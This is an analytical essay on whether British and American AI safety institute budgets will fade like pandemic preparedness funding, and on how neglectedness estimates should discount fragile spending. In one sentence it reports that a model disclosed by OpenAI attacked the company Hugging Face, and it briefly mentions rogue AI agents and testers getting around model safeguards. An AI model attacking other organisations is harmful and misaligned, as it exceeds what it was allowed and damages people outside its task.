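The pandemic cases differ too much to form a single pattern that AI budgets could match. In cash terms, none of the four budgets that rose had fallen back to its old level within the period measured. The 12 percent figure for influenza also exaggerates the decline, because the emergency money largely bought vaccines and drugs, and regular influenza funding was eight times higher in 2009 than in 2005. If AI budgets follow the pandemic record, they are therefore more likely to erode slowly than to collapse.

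### Downs on public attention

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that the American public rarely pays close attention to one domestic problem for long, even if the problem remains largely unsolved. He called this the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts may worry about a problem while the public does not. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who expect the government to solve the problem quickly. They gradually learn how much a solution would cost and that many people benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Some become discouraged, others get bored, and a newer problem usually takes its place. After that, the old problem gets little attention except during occasional revivals.

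Downs wrote that the programmes and institutions governments create during the alarm "almost always persist," and that the problem continues to get more attention on average than one the public has never noticed. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created for the War on Poverty in the 1960s. It was still operating in 1972, with far less money than it would have needed to reduce poverty decisively. Congress replaced it about three years later, but some programmes the office had started, such as Head Start, continued in other agencies.

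*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested Downs's idea on 2,071 changes to the organisation of the US government between 1933 and 1982. A change meant that the government created a body, abolished one outright, or replaced one with another that worked on similar problems. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In five areas, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs's view that attention stays above its old level.

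That support is weaker than it looks. The five areas exclude housing, which peaked in the 1940s and, by the study's counts, was less active per year after its peak than before. Health, the area closest to pandemics, peaked in the 1970s, at the end of the data, so Peters and Hogwood could not compare activity before and after its peak. They also counted reorganisations, not money, so their results cannot show whether budgets fell after the peaks.

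Their finding about succession is more useful for AI. After creating a burst of new bodies, governments usually replaced or reworked them rather than abolishing them. In commerce, for instance, successions rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s. It is therefore ordinary for a government to rework a new body within a few years.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes also benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was not exciting or had stopped being so. Most people have not yet suffered from an AI incident, so AI risk meets the first condition. It clearly meets the second, because the models that create the danger are also useful and profitable. But AI was still an exciting subject in 2026, so it did not meet the third. These conditions are only a rough guide, since political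 support for pandemic preparedness was already weak in 2021 even though COVID-19 had affected nearly everyone.

Applied to AI, Downs's account predicts that safety institutes will survive on less money than specialists want, with occasional increases when an incident revives attention. Britain fits this prediction fairly well. In October 2025 it planned to cut its institute's budget slightly and then hold it flat, but in October 2026 it added £120 million. The US institute has survived on a small budget, but Congress had not increased that budget by late November 2026, despite a year of incidents.

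### What voters reward

Governments might also neglect preparedness because it wins no votes. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this with data from more than 3,000 US counties and the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared each county's vote for the president's party with federal spending there on disaster relief and preparedness over the previous three years. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. They adjusted for disaster damage, the party's previous vote, lasting differences between counties and national changes from one election to the next.

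Raising disaster relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when the government started and finished a project within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices.

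However, voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, while relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Almost all preparedness spending is also for whole communities. The study therefore cannot establish whether voters overlook preparedness because it comes before a disaster or because the money doesn't go directly to individuals.

Healy and Malhotra estimated that preparedness was nevertheless an excellent investment. A 1 percent increase over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the following cycle by 0.105 percent, or $49.4 million. That is $7.37 of avoided damage for each dollar. A levee also keeps working in later cycles, so they added those benefits too, dividing by a further 1.17 for interest and 1.26 for wear with each four-year cycle. The sum of all the cycles is

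$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15.

This estimate is imprecise. The study's standard error implies a 95 percent range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for one cycle, or about $3 to $28 in total. The $15 is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra expected the next project to return somewhat less. The figure can't be used to estimate the return on testing AI models.

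Later research supports the finding on relief better than the finding on preparedness. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, point out that several studies confirmed that voters reward relief but did not measure prevention. In their own national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even when it meant higher taxes or less money for other programmes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Support for prevention covered disease outbreaks as well as natural disasters, and it was strong before COVID-19, at the height of the pandemic and after public concern had declined. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as others.

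These results can be reconciled with Healy and Malhotra's, because a survey can tell people what a candidate spent on prevention, but few voters know this at a real election. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may want prevention but hear much more about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster. They also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. If this explanation is right, publicity could make preparedness more rewarding for politicians. An AI institute that stops publishing its assessments would lose some of that publicity.

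Healy and Malhotra's main result implies constantly low funding rather than a cycle, because voters who never reward preparedness would give politicians no reason to fund it. But Healy and Malhotra also suggest that a very prominent disaster can change priorities for a while. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, California voters approved $4.1 billion in bonds for flood control. In late 2006, 30 percent of New Orleans residents put repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern, although counting one concern instead of two priorities exaggerates the fall.

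This evidence predicts that governments will keep regular AI safety budgets small, spend more after a famous incident, and take more interest in compensating victims than in testing models. The British Budget of October 2026 fits the prediction about incidents but not the one about testing. According to Professional Security's figures, it gave the institute three times as much as the new unit for rogue AI agents. Neither sum goes directly to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra's results give little reason to think that either will win votes.

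### Reasons to expect the same pattern

The public rarely sees an institute's successes. If testers find a way around a model's safeguards and the developer fixes it before release, there is no attack for people to remember. OpenAI and Anthropic have credited the British institute with such discoveries, but in technical documents that few voters read.

Governments can easily cancel even preparedness programmes that voters can see. In the late 1990s FEMA, the US emergency management agency, gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million each through a programme called Project Impact. Healy and Malhotra found that the Democrats, who then held the presidency, did slightly better in the counties that took part, though other differences between counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in February 2001, on the day an earthquake struck the Seattle area.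 Supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage there.

The evidence that AI money follows incidents is mixed. Britain increased its funding after months of incidents. In the United States, supporters were already seeking more money when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its models had attacked Hugging Face, an AI software company. The administration had requested a larger budget for the US institute in the spring, and Representative Jay Obernolte had proposed $100 million a year for it in June. The attack gave supporters a new argument, and Obernolte told a hearing the week of the disclosure that it underscored the urgency of the institute's mission, according to FedScoop.

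AI institutes may also lose staff faster than public health agencies do, because their experts can earn much more at private companies and some governments plan to employ them for short periods. If an institute has 30 staff who each stay for two years, 15 leave every year, so a one-year hiring freeze would halve its staff even if its budget stayed level. By comparison, CDC lost about 27 percent of its staff in fourteen months, even with dismissals as well as resignations.

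### Reasons to expect a different one

Several AI incidents made the news in 2026 alone, whereas years usually passed between the major outbreaks that raised preparedness budgets. If there is a new incident before every annual budget, public interest may not have time to fade. Peters and Hogwood made a similar exception for wars and energy crises, which can keep an issue alive whether or not the public is bored with it.

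However, frequent harm does not necessarily lead to preparedness. In Healy and Malhotra's data, 95 percent of county records included at least one damaging disaster in the three years before an election, yet preparedness spending did not rise significantly with the damage. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that traced opposition to misconceptions or a lack of information, not to inexperience with disasters. Repeated alarms may even reduce concern. Ashley Fox, a public policy scholar, wrote in the first months of COVID-19 that constant alarm wears people down and makes them apathetic.

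Commercial use also keeps AI in public view and gives companies a reason to support testing. HM Treasury presented the British security package partly as a way to give investors confidence and help businesses adopt AI. The trade association techUK had asked for more money for the institute. No comparable group of businesses asks for disease surveillance.

But interest in AI is different from concern about its risks. Fox argued that the familiar, flu-like symptoms of COVID-19 made people underestimate it, and everyday use of chatbots could likewise make people underestimate AI's risks. Companies may also prefer an institute that develops standards and reassures customers to one that publishes embarrassing test results.

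The institutes' budgets are small, so protecting them would cost little. The US institute's $10 million is between 1 and 2 percent of what CDC's main preparedness grant to states receives. But a small budget also has few defenders outside government, and keeping it level may not be enough. If each new generation of models costs more to test, an institute with a flat budget will have to test fewer models or test them less thoroughly.

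Security agencies' interest is probably a better reason to expect the money to last, because they need to know how a model could help an attacker whether or not voters are paying attention. According to Transformer, the British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. These connections give people inside government a reason to notice if the institute's work declines.

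Demand for testing does not guarantee that a particular institute will survive. Congress could give the most important tests to the National Security Agency, as one bill introduced in November 2026 proposes. Security agencies also have less use for published research or for work on risks that do not involve an attacker, so both could shrink even if total spending on testing grew.

### A change of purpose

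At least in Britain and the United States, the institutes' funding has changed less than their work. Britain later added more than enough money to reverse its planned cut, and the US appropriation stayed level, but both governments changed their institutes' focus. The US institute did more work on competition between countries. In 2025, for example, it published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It later stopped publishing its assessments of models.

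After 2003, by contrast, the American state preparedness grants continued to fund much the same work in health departments, but with less money each year.

In Peters and Hogwood's terms, the US institute's second name change is closer to maintenance, in which a body continues with the same task, while the June 2025 change is closer to succession. Peters and Hogwood attribute successions partly to mistakes governments make when they act quickly and partly to new political priorities. New priorities are the more likely explanation for the June 2025 change, because it came a few months after a new administration took office. The British change is harder to classify, since most of the original work continued.

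This contrast between money and purpose is not strong evidence against the pandemic pattern. A minister can change an institute's purpose in one announcement, while a gradual decline in funding can take several budgets to become visible. Even if AI safety funding were going to decline as the state grants did, a change of purpose might have come first.

Political interest in AI safety seems to have cooled in 2025, when both countries removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but the institutes' budgets mostly held. That is mildly encouraging, though the lull lasted only about a year.

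### Observations that would test the analogy

A proper test requires a longer period of falling public attention to AI risks and a measure of attention that is independent of budgets. Peters and Hogwood measured attention with Gallup polls in which Americans named the most important problem facing the country. A count of news reports about AI incidents could measure attention to AI risks. The table lists some budget decisions to compare with these measures.

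| What to watch | Would support the pandemic pattern | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Next British spending review | Regular budget stays at or below £60 million as the additional money runs out | Regular budget rises enough to keep the new staff |
| US appropriations to 2031 | Congress raises the budget after an incident, then lets it shrink | Budget holds or grows through two quiet years |
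| Canada's founding money, due to end by 2029 | Money lapses without a replacement | Government renews it during a quiet period |
| Japan's regular budget | Too small to keep staff hired with supplementary money | Pays for the planned 100 staff in fiscal 2028 |
| Staff and completed tests | Both fall after attention does, even with level funding | Both hold steady or grow |

The timing of a cut matters as much as its size. If a budget falls while AI incidents are still in the headlines, general austerity or political hostility is a more likely cause than fading attention. If an institute's budget fell by the same percentage as the rest of its department's, that would also be weak evidence of neglect.

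Increases can be just as ambiguous. The administration made its 2027 request before the Hugging Face attack, but Congress would vote on it afterward, so supporters of either view could cite an approval as evidence. A large permanent increase after a year without serious incidents would be much better evidence that funding does not depend on alarm.

Healy and Malhotra's method would be hard to apply to an AI institute because its spending is not spread across counties. Researchers could instead adapt the surveys that Gilens and colleagues used, asking voters to choose between candidates who differ on funding for AI testing and on compensation after an AI incident. If voters favoured testing only after reading about it in the survey, the institutes' main political problem would be public unawareness of their work rather than opposition to it.

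## Whether neglectedness estimates should discount fragile spending

We will need several more years of budgets to see whether governments let AI safety money erode as the state preparedness grants did. People choosing between causes need an estimate of current government spending before then, so they have to decide whether to fully count a budget that may lapse. Discounting it is sound in principle, but the correction is usually small, and in some cases it should be zero.

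### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

A blog post by Karnofsky (2013), *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, gave an early version of the framework. GiveWell Labs, a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, looked for causes with little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. The project later became Open Philanthropy and is now called Coefficient Giving. The current criteria, in its *Strategic Cause Selection*, favour causes that get less attention from donors, businesses and governments. Because these criteria take government money into account, it matters whether that money will last.

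Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a quantitative version of the ITN framework in late 2014, according to the reference entry *ITN framework*. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours adopted this version and explains it in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Multiplying the three factors gives the good done by an extra dollar, because the intermediate units cancel.

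| Factor | What it measures | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (importance) | The benefit of solving the problem | Good done ÷ % of problem solved |
| Solvability (tractability) | Progress from a proportional rise in resources | % of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How far an extra dollar raises the total | % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar |

Suppose a field spends $50 million a year, so another $1 million is a 2 percent increase. If each 1 percent increase solves 0.01 percent of the problem, and solving 1 percent of the problem saves 1,000 years of healthy life, the extra $1 million saves 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 20 years of healthy life. If the field already spent $100 million, the same $1 million would be a 1 percent increase and would save 10 years.

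80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points represent a tenfold difference. A problem with $10 million of direct spending a year gets 8 points for neglectedness, one with $100 million gets 6 and one with $1 billion gets 4. The organisation treats a gap of three points or less between two problems' total scores as a close call. These scores make it easy to judge whether a correction to a budget is large enough to matter.

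Oesterheld (2020), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, points out that people usually measure neglectedness by how much others spend or how little others care, because both are easier to observe than the value of the next dollar. He argues that these measures are hard to translate into that value because returns diminish at different rates in different causes. The essay *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

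### The case for logarithmic returns

The usual translation assumes that the benefit from a field grows with the logarithm of the money spent on it. If S is total spending and k is a constant that reflects how large and how solvable the problem is, then

benefit = k × ln(S) + a constant,

and the value of one more dollar is the slope of that curve, k/S. Doubling S always adds the same benefit, but each doubling costs twice as much as the one before. A dollar is therefore worth half as much in a field that spends twice as much.

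One argument for this curve assumes that nobody can guess, even to an order of magnitude, how much work a single problem needs. As a rough test for such uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing the true figure. Raising spending from $1 million to $10 million is then about as likely to solve the problem as raising it from $10 million to $100 million.

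Another argument covers fields with many separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and are largely unrelated to their benefits, and that no single discovery is worth far more than all the others. If about as many problems cost $10 million as cost $1 million, solving the harder group costs ten times as much for the same total benefit.

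Some evidence suggests that real fields behave like this. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries accumulated at a steady pace while resources grew exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt, who reached the idea independently, notes the same pattern in American drug approvals, though other causes may also have slowed approvals.

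The rule fits less well at the beginning and end of a field. In one of Cotton-Barratt's spreadsheet models, researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5 percent harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, the value of extra work should halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4, because few problems were left and each got more attention. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9, close to the prediction.

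Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic returns in mature scientific fields but square-root returns in new ones. The result for new fields is more relevant here, because governments have funded AI safety institutes only since 2023. With square-root returns, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1/√S, where S is total spending, rather than to 1/S as with logarithmic returns. An error in counting total spending therefore distorts the estimate of that value less.

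Some preparedness spending follows neither curve. A half-built high-containment laboratory is useless, so the second half of the money adds far more value than the first. A fragile budget for such a project can be worth less than any smooth curve implies, because a lapse halfway through wastes the money already spent.

### Counting money that nobody has spent yet

The reference entry *Neglectedness* defines the term by the resources "currently allocated" to a problem. That definition suits a problem that needs solving this year, but for a danger that may arrive in ten years, the money others spend in the meantime matters too.

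Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, builds this into a model. He takes S to be all the resources that a problem will receive before the moment when someone needs the solution, and he weights them by relevance. He used the model to compare work on the safety of AI that arrives within 20 years with work on AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. Three ratios decide the answer:

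- the probability of early arrival compared with late arrival (median estimate 0.22);
- the usefulness of today's work if AI comes early compared with late, since people can foresee the near future better (1.5);
- the total resources that the late problem would receive compared with the early one (10).

The medians come from small groups of researchers at his institute. Their product is 3.3, so the estimated value of extra work on early arrival was about three times that of extra work on late arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. If both problems had been expected to receive the same total future spending, the product would have been about 0.33, and work on late arrival would have been more valuable.

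A persistence discount is a partial forecast of the same kind, because it lowers the total to account for money that may disappear but leaves out new money that may arrive. The model therefore supports looking ahead in general, but not looking ahead only at losses.

Cotton-Barratt also gives the best reason for caution. His first model assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do later, which he considers unrealistic. In his second model, early work attracts later work, and the total grows exponentially. An analyst using this model compares the work done so far on each problem, because a 1 percent addition now permanently remains a 1 percent addition. With a median ratio of 3 for past work, the product was about 0.66, so work on late arrival became about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

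The second model needs no persistence discount, because a legislature that cancels next year's budget can't undo the work an institute has already done. A lapse in funding would matter only if it slowed the field's later growth, for instance by driving trained staff into other work.

80,000 Hours admits that it has no general way to account for future effort and suggests considering where resources are heading as well as where they are today. This is sensible advice, but two analysts could follow it and get different answers.

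### Four invented budgets

The following examples show how much fragility changes an estimate. All the figures are invented.

If a government gives a programme $100 million a year, and each year after the first there is a 20 percent chance that the budget ends for good, expected spending is $100 million in the first year, $80 million in the second and $64 million in the third. Over three years that comes to $244 million, or 81 percent of the $300 million an analyst would get by assuming the budget is permanent. Over ten years it is $446 million out of $1,000 million, or 45 percent.

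The table gives the share of face value that counts for three survival rates.

| Yearly chance of survival | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 67% | 45% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 65% | 44% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 80% | 64% |

How much to discount fragile spending can depend as much on the planning period as on the funding's survival rate. Someone who expects dangerous AI within three years should hardly discount spending on today's AI safety institutes, while someone planning for a pandemic at any time in the next 20 years should discount today's preparedness grants heavily, even if both think the budgets are equally fragile.

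An 80 percent survival rate also implies steeper losses than most of the pandemic record shows. American state and local preparedness funding fell by about 5 percent a year in cash terms between 2003 and 2009 but never ended. That decline has the same expected total as a 95 percent chance of survival each year, so the bottom row describes that funding better than the top one.

Suppose a field has an equal chance of receiving $40 million a year or $160 million a year for the whole period. Its expected funding is $100 million a year, but an extra dollar is worth k/40 in the poor case and k/160 in the rich one. The average is k/64, or 1.56 times the k/100 that an extra dollar would be worth if the field had a steady $100 million. Uncertainty raises the expected value of an extra dollar because the dollar gains more value when money is short than it loses when money is plentiful. Cotton-Barratt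 makes the same point when he says to average 1/S rather than S.

This would be a large effect if it applied to yearly swings in funding. Usually it doesn't.

**Stocks.** Now suppose the field receives $40 million one year and $160 million the next, alternating indefinitely, and spends the money on capacity such as laboratories and trained staff. A fifth of the capacity decays each year, so

capacity this year = 0.8 × last year's capacity + this year's spending.

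Steady spending of $100 million a year supports a capacity of 500, while alternating spending makes capacity swing between 467 and 533. If the value of an extra dollar depends on capacity instead of on that year's spending, it is on average only 0.4 percent higher under alternating spending than under steady spending. The excess falls from 56 percent because laboratories built in a high-spending year still exist in the low-spending year that follows.

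Faster decay or longer funding gaps weaken this protection. The excess is about 4 percent if half the capacity decays each year, as it might at an institute whose staff stay for two years, or if a fifth decays each year but the field gets five rich years followed by five poor ones. A short budget gap therefore does much more harm to a body staffed on short contracts than to one that owns equipment, but even then the effect on neglectedness is modest. The model leaves out the cost of firing and rehiring people, which could be large.

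**Share.** Governments are seldom a field's only source of money. If a government supplies a share g of the total and an analyst counts its money at a fraction c of face value, the field's neglectedness rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − g × (1 − c)).

With g at 30 percent and c at 45 percent, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.835, or about 1.20, so even the harsh ten-year discount from the first example makes the field look only 20 percent more neglected. Setting c at 80 percent, which fits the state grants better, reduces the increase to 6 percent. If returns follow a square root, as they may in a new field, the 20 percent increase becomes 9 percent.

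The variance effect shrinks in the same way. If unpredictable funding, which could be either $40 million or $160 million, makes up 30 percent of a field's expected total and the rest is steady, the 56 percent excess falls to about 3 percent.

On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, a 20 percent rise in neglectedness adds 0.16 points to a cause's score. If the government supplied all of the field's money, counting that money at 45 percent would add 0.7 points, still well inside the three-point range that the organisation calls close. A persistence discount can therefore change the ranking of two causes only if their scores were already close.

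### Money that returns

The discounts so far assume that a lapsed budget never comes back, but governments have repeatedly found new money for pandemic preparedness after a scare. If the earlier budget with an 80 percent chance of surviving each year also has a 20 percent chance each year of being restored after a lapse, its expected spending over ten years rises from 45 percent to 62 percent of what an unbroken budget would provide. The figure is 80 percent if the restored budget is twice the original size, and 98 percent if it is three times the size. Spending in a field with frequent lapses may therefore need almost no discount if the revivals are large.

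New money can also come from outside government. Philanthropists had been spending $10 million to $15 million a year on lead poisoning when Coefficient Giving launched a fund against it in 2024. The fund spent $42 million in its first year. An estimate of the problem's neglectedness based on philanthropic spending just before the launch would soon have been wrong by a factor of more than three, far more than most persistence discounts would correct.

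Surges in spending cancel the discount only if they come before the solution is needed. A supplemental that Congress passes during a pandemic is too late to prepare the country for that pandemic, though it may help with the next one. For AI, the timing depends on whether a smaller incident would alarm governments before a catastrophe did. Britain's additional £120 million came after a series of security incidents that killed nobody, so it would count in full towards preparation for anything worse. If a field's first serious warning is likely to be the catastrophe itself, an analyst should keep most of the discount.

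A lapse in funding can also be evidence about the value of the work. 80,000 Hours cautions that neglectedness is a good guide only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. If a government ends a programme because it achieved little, the constant k may be lower than the analyst thought, and the fall in k can outweigh the fall in S. The spending record alone doesn't show whether the government lost interest or found that the programme wasn't working.

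### The same rule for every cause

An analyst who discounts AI safety budgets because governments are fickle has to discount biosecurity budgets for the same reason. If governments supply the same share of money in both fields and that money is equally fragile, the discount lowers both fields' estimated spending by the same percentage and doesn't change which one ranks as more neglected.

Discounting government money can change how causes rank on neglectedness if governments fund a larger share of one than another. Suppose governments supply 30 percent of the money for AI safety and 80 percent of the money for biosecurity, and an analyst counts government money at 45 percent of its face value. AI safety then looks 20 percent more neglected and biosecurity 79 percent more, so biosecurity gains by about half relative to AI safety. These shares are invented, but governments probably do pay for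 more of biosecurity, because companies and philanthropists do much of the work on AI safety. A discount meant to show how neglected AI risk is could therefore end up strengthening the case for work on pandemics.

Private spending should be discounted for fragility too. Coefficient Giving re-evaluates its funds periodically and sometimes winds a programme down, and a company can close a safety team without legislative approval. If an analyst discounts only government budgets, the estimate partly reflects which budgets are public enough to track.

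The extra dollar may be fragile too. Suppose that all the money in a field counts at a fraction c. Total effective spending is then cS, and an effective dollar is worth k/(cS). But if the extra dollar is just as likely to lapse as the rest, only a fraction c of it counts, so its value is

c × k ÷ (cS) = k/S.

A discount for the risk that existing spending will lapse cancels exactly for a campaigner who persuades Congress to add a dollar a year to an existing grant, because the added dollar carries the same risk. The discount is legitimate for a donor who pays for a finished piece of work today, since that dollar can't lapse. Before applying the discount, an analyst should therefore ask whether the money the estimate is meant to guide could itself lapse.

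### Three deductions from one budget

The relevance share and the delivery gap also reduce how much of a budget should count. An analyst who wants a single figure can multiply:

effective spending = budget × relevance share × delivery × persistence.

If 60 percent of a $100 million budget is relevant, 80 percent of the work it pays for is delivered, and the result is counted at 70 percent for persistence, effective spending is about $34 million. The danger is counting the same event in more than one of these percentages.

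CDC's loss of 27 percent of its staff could easily be counted twice. Someone might lower the delivery figure to 73 percent because fewer people remain to do the work, then lower persistence to 73 percent too because the cuts make the programme look fragile. Multiplying the two gives 53 percent, which turns a loss of about a quarter into a loss of almost half. Staff cuts should lower persistence only if they make a future budget cut more likely, and then only by that added risk.

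A change of purpose creates a similar problem. If an institute moves a tenth of its budget from catastrophic risk to fraud, its relevance share falls. The money has not lapsed, so persistence should stay where it was. Analysts can avoid most of these errors by fixing the definitions in advance:

- Persistence is the expected share of today's budget that legislatures will still provide, whatever the programme then does with it.
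- Relevance is the share of the money provided that goes to the risk under comparison.
- Delivery is the work that the relevant money buys, compared with what it would buy in a well-run programme.

The delivery figure also needs checking because a gap may affect new money too. If an agency can't hire engineers, another dollar given to it will also sit unspent. By the same algebra as before, a gap that applies equally to old and new money leaves the value of an extra dollar at k/S. Such a gap raises neglectedness only for someone who can avoid it by spending elsewhere.

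### Stabilising a budget or filling the gap

Knowing that a budget is fragile may be more useful for choosing what to do within a field than for ranking fields. The programme with $100 million a year and an 80 percent chance of surviving each year would receive an average of $446 million over ten years. If a campaign raised the programme's yearly chance of survival to 90 percent, the average would rise by $205 million, to $651 million. A campaign that cost $5 million would break even with a 2.4 percent chance of success, assuming that a government dollar does as much good as a donor's. If a government dollar does a third as much, the break-even chance is about 7 percent.

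Advocacy comes out so far ahead in these calculations because one decision affects ten years of someone else's money. But the chance of success is a guess, and small changes in it are enough to change the result. 80,000 Hours lists political advocacy among the kinds of work whose cost-effectiveness is extremely hard to estimate, because circumstances keep changing. Success is hard to identify even afterwards. For example, Congress granted only a small part of the Alliance for Biosecurity's request for 2026, but nobody could say how much Congress would have added without the request, or whether it would have made cuts.

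It is also unclear what a campaign for stability should ask for. Congress took money from the Prevention and Public Health Fund despite its permanent appropriation, but moving CDC's overseas work into the base appropriation in 2018 succeeded. A campaign could therefore win a stronger legal guarantee and still not deliver the 90 percent.

If donors reliably fill the gap whenever a government stops paying, legislators have less reason to continue, and the donors' money replaces public money instead of adding to it. But donors can also provide stability directly. Coefficient Giving says that its multi-year commitments help attract strong staff and let grantees plan ambitiously, which is hard to do on yearly appropriations. Paying to keep a team together through a one-year lapse may do more good than giving the same sum when funding is plentiful, particularly if the work depends on people who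 would otherwise leave.

### The British institute and the American state grants

The method can be tried on two budgets, those of the British AI Security Institute and CDC's Public Health Emergency Preparedness (PHEP) grants to American health departments. The comparison covers four budget years for each, starting with 2026/27 in Britain and fiscal year 2027 in the United States. The relevance shares are the fractions of spending relevant to catastrophic AI risk and severe pandemics, respectively. These shares and the delivery figures are judgements, because neither government publishes the data needed to calculate them.

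| | UK institute | PHEP grants |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget at face value | £75–90 million ($100–120 million) | $735 million |
| Relevance share | 50–90% | 20–70% |
| Delivery | 80–100% | 75–95% |
| Persistence over four years | 69–97% | 74–97% |
| Effective annual spending | $28–104 million | $82–474 million |

The British budget is the planned £60 million a year plus a share of the new £120 million. The higher figure assumes the institute receives all the new money by March 2030, and the lower figure assumes it receives half. The conversion uses the same illustrative rate of $1.33 to the pound as the earlier comparison with the American institute.

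The lower limit for the institute's persistence is the lowest yearly survival rate still compatible with the record. By December 2026 the British, American, Canadian and Japanese institutes had existed for about eleven years between them, and none had closed. If the true chance of closure were 24 percent a year, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no closures in that time. The lower limit is therefore 76 percent survival a year, which gives a four-year count of 69 percent. The upper limit assumes 98 percent survival. This range is still too narrow, because all four institutes began during the same few years of strong interest in AI and their fates aren't independent.

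For the PHEP grants, the main known threat is the administration's proposal to cut them to $350 million. If that cut takes effect in 2027 and lasts, the grants will keep 48 percent of their value. The upper limit in the table is based on a 5 percent chance of the cut, and the lower limit on a 50 percent chance. The upper limit is probably closer to the truth because Congress rejected a cut of the same proportion a year earlier, but the executive branch might withhold money that Congress provides.

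At face value, the PHEP grants are about six times as large as the institute's £90 million. Persistence alone could reduce that ratio to 4.7 or raise it to 8.6, depending on which ends of the two persistence ranges are right. On the point scale that 80,000 Hours uses, the gap would change from 1.6 to between 1.3 and 1.9. It is uncertain whether the gap would grow or shrink, because the two ranges are almost the same.

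Relevance affects the ratio far more than persistence does. The PHEP grants pay for health departments to prepare for many kinds of emergency, so one analyst might count a fifth of the money as relevant and another 70 percent. The ratio can vary by a factor of more than six across the two relevance ranges, compared with less than two for persistence.

These figures cover only two programmes, so they can't show whether AI risk or pandemic risk is more neglected. That comparison would require total spending by governments, companies and donors in each field. If the institute supplied a tenth of the world's spending on AI safety, counting its share at 69 percent would raise the field's neglectedness by only 3 percent. An analyst with a week to improve the estimate would do better to find out how many of the institute's staff work on each subject than to refine the odds that it survives until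 2030.
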